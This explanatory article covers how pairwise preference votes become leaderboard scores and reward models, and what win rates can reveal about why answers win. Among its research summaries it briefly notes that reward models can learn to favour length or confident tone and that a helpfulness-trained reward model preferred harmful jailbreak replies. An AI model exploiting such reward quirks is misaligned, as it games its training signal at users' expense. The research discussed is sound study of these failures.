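# What reward models and pairwise win rates reveal about why one AI model is preferred

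## How choices between two answers become scores

A language model is a program that writes text in reply to a prompt. Many prompts, such as requests for advice, a bedtime story or an explanation of a tax rule, have no answer key. Developers therefore compare two replies to the same prompt, which together are called a response pair. A person or language model, called the annotator, chooses the better reply, and the record of that choice is called a preference label. Developers condense thousands or millions of these labels into scores, which they use to rank models and train new ones. A high score means that a model or an answer tends to win. It is much less clear whether anyone can tell from the score why it wins, and researchers disagree about this.

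### What a preference label contains

The simplest entry in a preference dataset has three parts: a prompt x, the answer y⁺ that the annotator chose, and the answer y⁻ that the annotator rejected. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) write this as (x, y⁺, y⁻) in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* People find it easier to choose between two answers than to score answers consistently. In *Chatbot Arena*, the paper behind the best-known public site for comparing models, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add that a site with tens of thousands of voters can hardly hold them all to one grading rubric, but it can ask each of them which of two answers is better.

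A label of this kind shows only that the chosen answer beat the one next to it. Lambert (2025) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one just less so. Annotators also work under instructions and time pressure, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that they may reward a confident tone even when the answer is false.

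Some developers collect more than a choice between two answers. In an early interface that Lambert describes, from the AI company Anthropic, annotators marked how strongly they preferred an answer on an eight-point scale and could add notes on the conversation. For training, though, the developers reduced the eight points to "chosen" and "rejected". This is still the most common practice, and the resulting label doesn't include the annotator's reasons.

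### Ranking models

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two uses of preference labels: evaluating models and training them. The prime example of evaluation is Chatbot Arena, a free website that opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. A visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two models, whose names stay hidden until the visitor votes. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models before voting for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". According to Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar*, every major lab uses the leaderboard, and Arena's paid evaluation service brings in revenue at a rate of about $100 million a year.

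In August 2024 the site released a log of about 1.8 million of these votes, whose contents Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) list in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*. Each entry has the names of the two models, the vote, a scrambled identifier for the voter, the time, the language of the prompt, the number of turns in the conversation, the lengths of the prompt and both answers, markers for code, mathematics and refusals, and seven tags for the kind of difficulty the prompt posed. No field records the voter's reason, and this release also omits the text of the prompts and answers.

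LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the site's open-source ranking code, includes a short program that builds a leaderboard from only three columns of data, which list model A, model B and the winner.

The simplest summary of those columns is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one model's answer wins over another's. But a model that has mostly met weak opponents will have a flattering overall win rate. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, deals with this by giving every language model one score, s, and assuming that the gap between two scores fixes the chance of winning:

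P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any number into a probability. A gap of zero gives 50%, and the probability approaches 100% as the gap grows. The gap equals the log-odds of A winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's chance of winning to its chance of losing. A computer searches for the scores that make all the recorded votes, taken together, as probable as possible.

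The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which updates ratings after every game and so gives recent games more weight. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but most of the models on the site stay the same from month to month. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, gave this as a reason in its post *Chatbot Arena* (2023) for moving to Bradley–Terry, where the order of the games makes no difference. LMSYS counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* sets out the current rules. A model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard, and the calculation reweights the votes because some pairs of models meet more often than others.

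Suppose model A wins 64% of its comparisons with model B. The odds are 0.64 / 0.36, or about 1.78 to 1, and the gap s_A − s_B is the natural logarithm of those odds, about 0.58. If B also wins 64% of the time against a model C, the two gaps add up to about 1.15, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if no voter has compared the two.

Leaderboards show larger numbers than these. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces Arena's older code, which uses a scale borrowed from chess where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. A 64% win rate, or odds of 1.78 to 1, is a lead of about 100 points on this scale, because the base-10 logarithm of 1.78 is 0.25 and 0.25 × 400 is 100. The code also sets the ratings around a starting value of 1,000. Arena rightly calls this kind of rescaling "purely cosmetic", since it doesn't change any predicted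 win rate.

Ranking models by score makes small leads look bigger than they are. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first for 16 to 22 November 2026 with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked seventh with 1503. On the 400-point scale, a 24-point lead is a win rate of about 53%. Even Kimi K3.1 Pro, in twenty-ninth place with 1482, should win about 44 of every 100 comparisons with the leader. An explanation of why the top model leads therefore has to account for a slight preference across a very large number of votes, many of which went against that model.

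### Training a reward model

A leaderboard score rates a whole model, and its calculation doesn't use the text of the answers. A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number for that answer. Developers usually build one from an existing language model. For example, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and added a layer that converts the network's internal state at the end of the answer (a long list of numbers) into one number, the reward.

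If r(x, y) stands for the reward of answer y to prompt x, the Bradley–Terry formula carries over directly:

P(y₁ beats y₂, given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Training consists of showing the network many labelled pairs and adjusting its weights so as to lower the average of this quantity, the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

The loss is small when the chosen answer's reward is well above the rejected answer's. If the chosen answer leads by 0.58, the formula gives the annotator's actual choice a probability of 64%, and the loss is 0.45. The loss is 0.69 if the rewards are equal and 1.02 if the rejected answer leads by 0.58. Training also adjusts the gap between the rewards more strongly when the formula gave the actual choice a lower probability, so the network changes most in response to the pairs it gets badly wrong. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory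 of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The leaderboard calculation is also logistic regression, but it has one adjustable number per model, while the reward model has billions of weights.

Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to supply the correct reward for any answer. But the rewards have no fixed zero, because adding 5 to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes none of the probabilities. So a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself, and the loss gives no basis for comparing the reward of an answer about taxes with the reward of a poem. The formula is also an assumption about how annotators choose, and what a fitted score recovers when that assumption fails is a separate question.

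Developers then use the reward model to train a language model, in a process called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Lambert breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Finally, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model replaces the annotators in this last step because they could not judge every answer. Developers can also use it more simply, to pick the best of several drafts. Either way, the reward model's preferences affect which answers users see. If the annotators favored long answers and the reward model learned that preference, the language model can learn it too.

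Some reward models, called generative reward models, write a critique of an answer before they score it. The critique reads like an explanation of the score, but the model wrote it, and the annotators who supplied the original labels may have had different reasons for their choices.

### Four meanings of "why"

Findeis and colleagues state that neither reward models nor summary statistics can explain why one text wins over another. Whether they are right depends on what kind of explanation is wanted, and there are at least four kinds. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives an example in which an annotator prefers a cautious answer that admits uncertainty to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat.

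The question can be read as asking how the two answers differ. Here one is longer and more cautious, and it contains the caveat. Anyone can establish this by comparing the texts, without any labels. But two answers of more than a few words differ in many ways, and most of those differences will have had nothing to do with the choice.

The question can also be which differences between answers predict the winner. To find out, an analyst needs a large collection of labels, and can then check whether longer answers, or answers with caveats, win more than half the time. But these features are correlated. A caveat adds words, so length could predict choices quite well even if annotators cared only about the caveat.

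A developer who plans to change a model usually wants to know which differences between answers cause one to be chosen over the other. A researcher could test this by deleting only the caveat from the cautious answer and asking for a new choice, or by padding the short answer with empty sentences and seeing whether it starts to win. Edits that change a reward model's score show what that score depends on, but people may react differently to the same edits.

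The usual preference dataset does not record why an annotator chose one answer over the other. Asking annotators is the direct way to find out, but their replies would not settle what caused the choice. An annotator who cites an answer's caveat might be right, or might have chosen the answer because it was longer and looked more thorough at a glance.

How much a feature contributes to one model's lead over another also depends on how often each model's answers have it. Suppose that caveats win votes, but models A and B include them equally often and on the same prompts. Caveats would then explain many individual choices but none of A's lead over B. A feature that only slightly affects each vote can still produce a visible lead if it appears in nearly all of one model's answers and almost none of the other's.

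Researchers differ on how much preference labels can reveal about the reasons for people's choices. Some think scores are enough, because a developer who can predict choices can rank and train models without knowing the reasons. Others add measured features to the Bradley–Terry model, as Arena does with style control, which estimates the models' scores while holding differences in length and formatting fixed. A third group examines the reward model's internal computations to try to find out which properties of an answer affect them. A fourth group tries to restate the preferences in a form that people can read. Some of these researchers produce a constitution, which is a short list of rules such as "select the more concise response". Others use an algorithm to find features in the data, which people or language models then describe in words.

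## The view that scores are enough

The main reason for thinking that a developer needs only a score is that people can often recognize a good result without being able to say what makes it good. If someone can pick the better of two answers, a program can learn from the picks, and nobody has to write down what "better" means.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* by training a simulated robot called Hopper to do backflips. A formula that rewards backflips would be hard to write, so the researchers watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip they preferred. One neural network learned to predict their picks, and another learned to move the robot in ways that raised the predicted reward. After 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips and land upright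 each time.

The researchers also tried the method on eight simulated robotics tasks that already had a correct reward, which they hid from the program. With 700 human comparisons per task, the results nearly matched those of ordinary training on the hidden reward. In one task, human comparisons worked better than comparisons computed from the true reward, apparently because people had been given a stated criterion, which was to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

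Christiano and colleagues call the reward a "latent factor explaining the human's judgments". Here, "explaining" means only, in a statistical sense, that differences in reward reproduce the person's choices. A reward can do that without corresponding to anything the person had in mind.

Chiang and colleagues, who designed Chatbot Arena, make a similar case for rankings. They define a model's score as the number that best fits the votes, and their margins of error remain valid even if the Bradley–Terry formula is wrong. To check the votes, they had graduate students act as experts and judge a sample of battles between GPT-4-Turbo and two weaker models. The students could look up facts with a search engine but did not know which model had written which answer. Arena's voters agreed with an individual expert 73% to 83% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time.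 Most of the disagreement between experts concerned prompts with no correct answer. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the voters' additional disagreement with experts to voters making mistakes or missing factual errors. Voters and experts both favored GPT-4-Turbo over Llama-2-13B, but the voters understated its lead. Its win rate was 81% among voters and 87% to 89% among experts.

A defender of scores can add that any list of reasons will be incomplete. A score can reflect a quality that annotators respond to but nobody has named, which a rubric would omit. And checking a proposed reason means seeing whether it predicts choices, which the score already does.

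How well a reward model captures the goal depends on the data. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward network captured only part of the goal. In the video game Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it repeated the same volley forever. The early comparisons were of clumsy play, so they gave the network little basis for judging later behavior.

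### What the fit recovers

Most analyses of the Bradley–Terry model assume that true scores exist and ask how quickly the fit finds them. Pukdee and colleagues start from the data instead. Let P(x, y, y′) be the probability that a record in the dataset has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The records then determine how likely y is to win whenever it meets y′ on that prompt:

P(y beats y′, given x) = P(x, y, y′) / [P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)]

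This choice probability is all the information about preferences that the records contain, and it exists whether or not the annotators had anything like a score in their heads. The Bradley–Terry model can represent it exactly only under a factorization condition. There must be a positive number h(x, y) for each answer such that, for every pair that the data compare,

P(x, y, y′) / P(x, y′, y) = h(x, y) / h(x, y′)

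The odds that one answer is preferred to another must therefore be a ratio of two numbers, one for each answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of its number, h. Multiplying every h for a prompt by the same factor adds a constant to every score but changes no ratio, so the scores have no fixed zero.

One way to satisfy the condition is to draw winners and losers independently. Suppose that for each prompt someone draws the chosen answer from one distribution, p₊, and the rejected answer from another, p₋. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry model then fits, with the score

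r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

If an answer makes up 30% of the winners for a prompt and 10% of the losers, its score is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If another answer makes up 20% of the winners and 40% of the losers, its score is the logarithm of one half, or −0.69. The gap of 1.79 corresponds to 6-to-1 odds, so the first answer should win 86% of comparisons between the two. Conversely, whenever the Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of choice probabilities, some pair of independent distributions would produce the same probabilities.

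Real data can violate the condition. Pukdee and colleagues mention the case where someone writes the better answer by editing the worse one, so the two are far from independent. Circular preferences also violate it. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, no three scores can reproduce those rates. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every pair, no matter how many votes are collected.

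When the condition fails, the fit converges on the Bradley–Terry probabilities closest to the real ones, meaning those with the lowest Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averaged over all pairs. KL divergence measures how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. Pairs that appear more often in the data count for more in the average, so the scores depend partly on which answers the developer chose to compare.

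Pukdee and colleagues tested this with synthetic data. They built one set of choice probabilities that satisfied the condition and another that violated it but had the same best-fitting scores. After about 131,000 comparisons, the fitted scores were close to those scores in both cases. The predicted win probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points when the condition held and 6.6 when it didn't.

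They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 response pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general-purpose dataset that was one of the four. The model trained on UltraFeedback agreed with 82% of the test labels, which came from another reward model. The two trained on mainly safety-related comparisons agreed with 74% and 75%. The claim that scores predict new choices is therefore strongest when those choices resemble the ones used in training.

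Under the independence condition, a reward measures exactly how much more often an answer appears among winners than among losers. It does not show why, because neither p₊ nor p₋ refers to any property of the answer, such as its accuracy or tone.

### The same total from different reasons

Suppose voters compare models A and B 1,000 times. In 720 of these comparisons, the two answers are equally good, and the votes split 360 to 360. In the other 280, the answers differ in one respect, and A wins every time. A gets 360 + 280 = 640 votes, a win rate of 64%.

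Suppose the 280 battles are the ones where B made a factual error. Or suppose B's facts were correct, and these are the battles where A used headings and bullet points while B wrote a plain paragraph. The win rate is 64% in both cases, so anything computed from it is also the same. B's developer should fix the model's knowledge in the first case and its layout in the second, but can't tell which from a table that lists only model A, model B and the winner. Style control is meant to separate such cases.

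The score also predicts new votes only while the mix of battles stays the same. If the decisive difference came up in 10% of battles rather than 28%, A's win rate would fall to 55%, even though neither the models nor the voters' tastes had changed. Someone who knew what the difference was could predict this fall.

A reward model has an advantage here because its input includes the text of the answers. A model trained on the first set of votes could learn to penalize errors, and one trained on the second could learn to reward bullet points. The two models would score new answers differently. But each would still output a single number per answer, and a developer could not tell from one such number which of these the model had learned to do.

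### One score per model

The Bradley–Terry model can predict how A will do against C from each one's results against B, because the gaps between scores add up. This follows from the choice axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce stated in 1959, under which the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available.

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu used two recordings of the same piece of music to point out where scores should not be enough. A listener compares the recordings on the few details that differ, so the better one wins more reliably than its general appeal would suggest. The choice between either recording and something quite different is a matter of taste.

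Language models come in families of near-copies too. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for Debreu's effect in Arena's log of 1.8 million votes. They added a multiplier, k, to the usual formula:

log-odds that A beats B = k × (s_A − s_B)

k is 1 for unrelated models. If k is above 1 for related models, votes between them are more lopsided than their scores imply. The researchers sorted pairs by family before looking at any votes, and repeated the analysis on a smaller set of votes from 2025. The table gives their estimates, excluding ties, with 95% intervals in brackets.

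| Relation between the two models | Votes from 2023–24 | Votes from 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 (1.20–1.76) | 1.23 (0.97–2.37) |
| Different sizes in one generation | 1.26 (1.14–1.34) | 1.21 (1.01–1.45) |
| Same lab, different generation | 1.12 (1.01–1.19) | 1.16 (1.00–1.34) |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57%, and one of 70% to 76%. For example, the results of Meta's Llama 3 70B and the smaller Llama 3 8B against the same other models imply that the 70B model should win 60.3% of the votes between them. It won 64.7% of the 7,797 votes, a lead of about 105 points on Arena's scale, compared with the 73 predicted from the indirect results.

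The evidence from 2025 is weaker. That set has about a thirteenth as many votes, and each interval reaches or nearly reaches 1, although the three multipliers together do differ from what the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The multipliers also depend on how ties are counted. Related models tie more often than unrelated ones, and if each tie counts as half a win, the older multipliers shrink to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06.

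Bakshi and colleagues then asked whether the similarity of the answers could explain the effect. In the 2025 votes, similar wording predicted lopsided results so well that knowing the models' family relations barely improved the prediction. In a sample of 2024 votes, similar formatting was the best single predictor, and knowing family relations still improved the prediction. In both sets of votes, similarity of wording or formatting predicted the effect better than similarity of meaning did.

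Debreu's idea would explain this pattern. If two sibling models share a tone and a layout, voters must choose between them on the few remaining differences. The reasons for a choice would then depend on which two answers are being compared, which a single score per model cannot express. But Bakshi and colleagues have not established the cause, and the same pattern could arise if voters disagree about qualities that siblings share.

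They also tested the full axiom, which is impossible with Arena's votes because voters see only two answers at a time. Four language models acted as judges and chose among three answers. When one answer was a near-copy of another, it took votes mainly from the answer it resembled, as Debreu would expect. But the effect was small, and only two of the four judges clearly showed it when the researchers compared choices within each prompt.

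Uneven attention can also distort the odds. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (July 2026) shows that the Bradley–Terry fit can be wrong even with unlimited data if evaluators examine some pairs more closely than others. But attention alone would not explain the result for siblings. As Bakshi and colleagues point out, it predicts less decisive votes between answers that are hard to tell apart, whereas near-copies get more decisive ones.

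The error from ignoring family relations between models hardly affects rankings. Correcting it moved the average model by 2.2 points and none by more than 8, because about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models. This supports the case for scores. The error does matter to a lab that wants to know how much better its new version is than the old one, but the lab can compare the two directly. In simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate to within three points.

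It is still unclear whether reward models have the same problem. They often learn from two answers by the same language model, which are closer to copies than most pairs of answers. But a reward model scores each answer given its prompt, so a problem with scoring whole models does not necessarily apply to it.

### Pooling people and prompts

A score also averages over everyone who voted. Suppose 60 of 100 voters like short answers and choose the concise model A over the detailed model B 90% of the time. The other 40 like detail and choose A 10% of the time. If everyone votes once, the expected number of votes for A is 54 from the first group and 4 from the second, or 58 in all. The gap between the scores is then 0.32, which indicates a slight preference for A that no voter holds. If each group were scored separately, the gap would be 2.20 in A's favor for the first group and 2.20 in B's favor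 for the second.

The pooled score still gives the correct probability for the next vote from this public, 58%, so checking its predictions would not reveal the split. If the group sizes were swapped, to 40 voters for brevity and 60 for detail, B would lead with 58% without any individual changing their mind. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) describes the standard fit as treating differences between users as noise around a shared ranking. Similarly, *PEBS* (2026) argues that when raters use a rating scale in different ways, pooling their ratings produces a reward model of an average rater who matches no individual annotator.

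Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call this kind of missing information "hidden context". It covers anything that affects the choice but is not part of the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or what instructions they had. They prove that if the data compare all pairs of answers equally often, the fitted scores rank answers by Borda count, a quantity from voting theory that measures an answer's average chance of beating the alternatives.

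Ranking answers by win rate can give a sharply different order from ranking them by average benefit. In one paper's example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions, and most of its users come from high-income families. These students would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. Suppose they make up 80% of users and lose one unit of benefit from reading about it, while the other 20% gain ten. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, so the chatbot should mention the grant. But an answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons with one that doesn't, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

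A vote records which answer someone preferred but not how much was at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of average benefit, even from unlimited data. They also prove that, under mild conditions, the order of the fitted scores does match the order of average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer, independently of the others. The order can be wrong when hidden context affects some answers much more than others, as income does with advice about grants.

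The researchers tested the idea on a public dataset from Anthropic. Annotators chose the more helpful answer for half of its labels and the less harmful one for the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then gave the models pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful replies. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful reply 52% of the time, the one trained on harmlessness 4%, and the combined one 25%. The combined model's score mixed the two standards and did not record which one a given label came from.

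The authors keep the scores but give each answer a range of them. Their network outputs an average and a spread, which is wide where the labels conflict. From this they compute r², the share of the variation in scores that the visible text accounts for. It was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for the two combined, so the missing information had a measurable effect. In one version, judging each answer by the low end of its range cut the share of harmful replies preferred from 32% to 13%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. The method needed no record of which standard the annotators had used, which counts in favor of working with scores. But a low r² shows only that something is missing. Someone has to read the answers with the widest ranges to find out what it is, as the authors recommend.

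Leaderboards can also hide differences between voters. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two imaginary populations choosing among six models, a to f. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from a to f and 40% rank them in the opposite order. The second consists of ten equal groups with assorted rankings. Every pair of models gets the same result in both populations, so the Bradley–Terry ranking is also the same, with a first and f last. If people try only the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favorite, but 40% of the first find only the three models they like least.

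We could tell these populations apart with a log that links several votes to the same person, but the standard fit doesn't use that link. It is less clear how often real voters divide like this. Haghtalab and colleagues ran a simulation with rankings from Arena's 20 largest prompt categories to check whether the top k models ever left out a model that more than 1/k of users preferred to all of them. This happened for the top four and top five when users stuck closely to their category's ranking, but never when tastes within each category varied widely.

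In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026) make the strongest claim about real votes. They analyzed about 89,000 decisive Arena votes on 52 models, with prompts in 116 languages, and called the single global ranking "largely misleading". They argue partly that most votes cancel out, because a vote for one model over another is often matched by a vote the other way. They put the share that cancels at nearly two-thirds in the abstract and at 72% in the body. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the share is also 72% in the example with 1,000 votes, which had no opposed groups. There, B's 360 votes cancel 360 of A's, for a total of 720.

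Rankings fitted to a single language or language family predicted that group's votes better than the global ranking did, while rankings fitted to a single kind of task were not much better than the global one. Grok-4 was in the global top five but ranked last of 52 models among voters who wrote in Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers tested the rankings on the same votes they had fitted them to, and some groups had as few as 50 votes.

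Moondra and colleagues propose replacing the global ranking with a small set of rankings. A set "covers" a vote if at least one of its rankings gives the actual winner a high enough probability of winning. Five rankings covered 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21% at the same threshold. But this measure favors sets, because only one ranking has to fit each vote. A ranking with wide gaps between models and its exact reverse would together cover every vote, but the pair would not help predict which model wins.

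*Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) fitted a separate ranking for each of 115 active Arena users. The average correlation between a user's ranking and the global one was 0.04 with Bradley–Terry scores and 0.43 with Elo ratings. Such a large gap between two ways of scoring the same users suggests that much of the disagreement between individual and global rankings comes from fitting many scores to one person's votes.

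Moondra and colleagues had no record of who cast each vote, so they could not tell differences between people from inconsistency in one person. Rankings may also differ between languages because some models write worse Arabic than English, even if voters everywhere want the same things from an answer. A developer could use rankings by language to find where a model does badly, but would still have to work out whether grammar, tone or length caused the problem.

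## The view that measured features can explain a win rate

An answer's length, headings, bullet points and bold text are easy to count. Some researchers therefore add such measurements to the Bradley–Terry model. Fitting it gives a score for each AI model and a coefficient for each feature, which indicates how strongly that feature is associated with winning. On this view, an analyst can partly explain a win rate without asking voters for their reasons.

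### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced style control on Arena's leaderboard. The method uses four features of each answer: its length in tokens (words or pieces of words) and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. For each battle, the analyst takes the difference between the two answers in a feature f and divides it by their sum:

d = (f_A − f_B) / (f_A + f_B)

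The division makes the difference proportional. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens give a d of 0.02, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens give 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens both times. The analyst then standardizes d, by subtracting its average over all battles and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies. This puts length and headers on the same scale. The four standardized differences, z₁ to z₄, go into the Bradley–Terry formula beside the scores:

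log-odds that A beats B = (s_A − s_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

A computer then fits the four coefficients (γ) together with the scores.

Each coefficient is the change in log-odds associated with a difference of one standard deviation in that feature, with the two models and the other three features held fixed. LMSYS found a coefficient of 0.249 for length, so an answer that was longer by one standard deviation had 28% higher odds of winning (e^0.249 ≈ 1.28). Between two equally strong models, that is a win rate of 56% instead of 50%. The coefficients for lists, headers and bold were much smaller, at 0.031, 0.024 and 0.019. A model's score estimates how it would do if its answers matched its opponents' in all four features.

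In the earlier example, model A won 640 of 1,000 votes by winning half of 720 evenly matched battles and all of the other 280. If only A used headings in those 280 and the layouts matched in the rest, the fit attributes A's whole lead to headings and gives the two models equal scores. If factual errors decided the 280 and the layouts always matched, the gap between the scores stays at 0.58.

If A uses headings in every answer and B uses them in none, style control cannot separate the effect of headings from the effect of everything else about A. The coefficients therefore come mostly from battles in which a model formatted its answer more or less heavily than usual. Style control assumes that formatting has the same effect when the difference between models is a lasting one.

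In August 2024, the adjustment moved Grok-2-mini from sixth place to eighteenth and GPT-4o-mini from sixth to eleventh, while Claude 3 Opus rose from sixteenth to tenth.

### Where the method came from

LMSYS adapted an idea from automated evaluation. In the AlpacaEval benchmark, an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 prompts with those of a fixed baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a developer could raise a model's win rate just by asking it for longer answers. The baseline model's win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9% when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

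"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" fits a logistic regression with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt. It then sets the length term to zero to estimate what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. With this adjustment, when the same model was prompted to be more concise or more verbose, its win rate varied less, from 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet adjust for length, so this result suggests that AlpacaEval's AI judge favored long answers more than Arena's voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters were indifferent to length.

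The features can go beyond style. In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo rate answers from Arena conversations on 29 properties, such as friendliness, factual errors and support for the user's opinion. For each property they recorded +1, 0 or −1, depending on which answer did better, and fitted a regression to the choices of Arena's voters and of 32 language models. For most of these judges, the regression predicted about 80% of the choices.

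Voters liked answers that supported their stated opinions and disliked answers that admitted limits. All else equal, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 63% chance of winning when people judged and a 76% chance when GPT-4-Turbo did. Having fewer minor errors made almost no difference with either judge. Voters may have missed many of the errors, as Chiang and colleagues found when they compared Arena's voters with experts.

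A list like this covers more of what matters in an answer, but the measurements are less reliable. A short script can count headers, but a friendliness rating comes from a single language model. When four of the researchers checked GPT-4-Turbo's output, they agreed with 93% of its ratings for the basic properties and 85% of the errors it reported.

### What French voters preferred

Compar:IA is a French government website that works much like Arena. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 of its French-language votes, leaving out ties. Some conversations continued after the vote, so the researchers measured only the text the voter had already seen.

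The researchers fitted each of five formatting features alone, then all five together, then added length and seven measures of language. One of the seven is vocabulary variety, the share of different words within a 50-word window that moves through the answer. This measure hardly depends on length, unlike the share of different words in the whole answer. The table shows how much the odds of winning change with a one-standard-deviation difference in a feature. An asterisk marks estimates that the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

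| Feature | Alone | With the other formatting features | With length and language as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7%* |
| Emoji | +8.8% | +3.5% | +3.3% |
| Code blocks | +4.8% | +0.8%* | +2.4% |
| Length | – | – | +8.3% |
| Vocabulary variety | – | – | +16.8% |

The formatting fits cover 137,113 votes on 116 models, and the last column covers the 127,092 votes that had every measurement. The effects are modest. Between two evenly matched models, 11.0% higher odds raises the win rate from 50% to 52.6%, and 16.8% higher odds raises it to 53.9%. These odds increases can't be compared with LMSYS's coefficients, because Zilinskas and colleagues standardized the plain difference between answers instead of the proportional difference.

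The estimates for bold text and vocabulary variety changed least when the researchers varied the analysis. The estimate for variety stayed between 11% and 17% when they used a different formula, removed common function words, or removed capitalized words, which are often names. The variety measure could still reflect technical terms, so a high value doesn't necessarily mean richer language.

Averages over all votes can hide opposite preferences. Code blocks seemed to make no difference in the formatting fit, but they were associated with 13% higher odds of winning on coding prompts and 6% lower odds on writing prompts. These figures are tentative because the researchers sorted prompts by keyword and had not checked the sorting.

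Bold text also mattered less in longer conversations. In the fit with all features, it was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when the voter had sent one message, but only 3.1% when the voter had sent more. The figure for vocabulary variety fell only slightly, from 16.2% to 13.7%. Perhaps bold text helps voters find the main points, and matters less once they have seen how each model handles a follow-up. But voters decide whether to continue, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

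Adjusting for all the features moved 36 of the 116 models by ten or more places. The heavily formatted gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. Yet the eight features added after formatting raised the share of single votes that the fit classified correctly only from 63.5% to 64.2%, measured on the same votes used to fit it. Small effects can move a model many places because many models have similar ratings.

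### Why the credit is hard to divide

Nearly every estimate in the table shrinks when the fit includes other features. The estimate for lists falls from 16.8% to 1.7%. Long answers tend to have more lists, headers and bold text, so the estimate for a feature fitted alone also reflects the others. LMSYS's coefficient for lists likewise fell from 0.111 to 0.031 when the fit included length.

Including every feature doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose two equally strong models meet in 1,000 battles, and in 950 of them the longer answer also has more bold text. That answer wins 60% of those 950 battles. In the other 50, the shorter answer has more bold text, and only these battles can show which feature matters more. If the answer with more bold text wins 27 of them, the fitted coefficients are 0.28 for bold text and 0.12 for length. If it wins 23, the coefficients are swapped. Changing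 four votes out of 1,000 therefore reverses which feature appears to matter more, although their combined effect is 0.41 either way.

Compar:IA has far more votes than this, so its estimates are more precise, but the estimate for bold text still depends on which other features are in the fit. On the 127,092 votes with every measurement, the estimated increase in the odds of winning was 20.4% with only formatting features in the fit and 11.0% with all features. A claim that bold text raises the odds of winning by 11% is therefore incomplete without a list of the other features.

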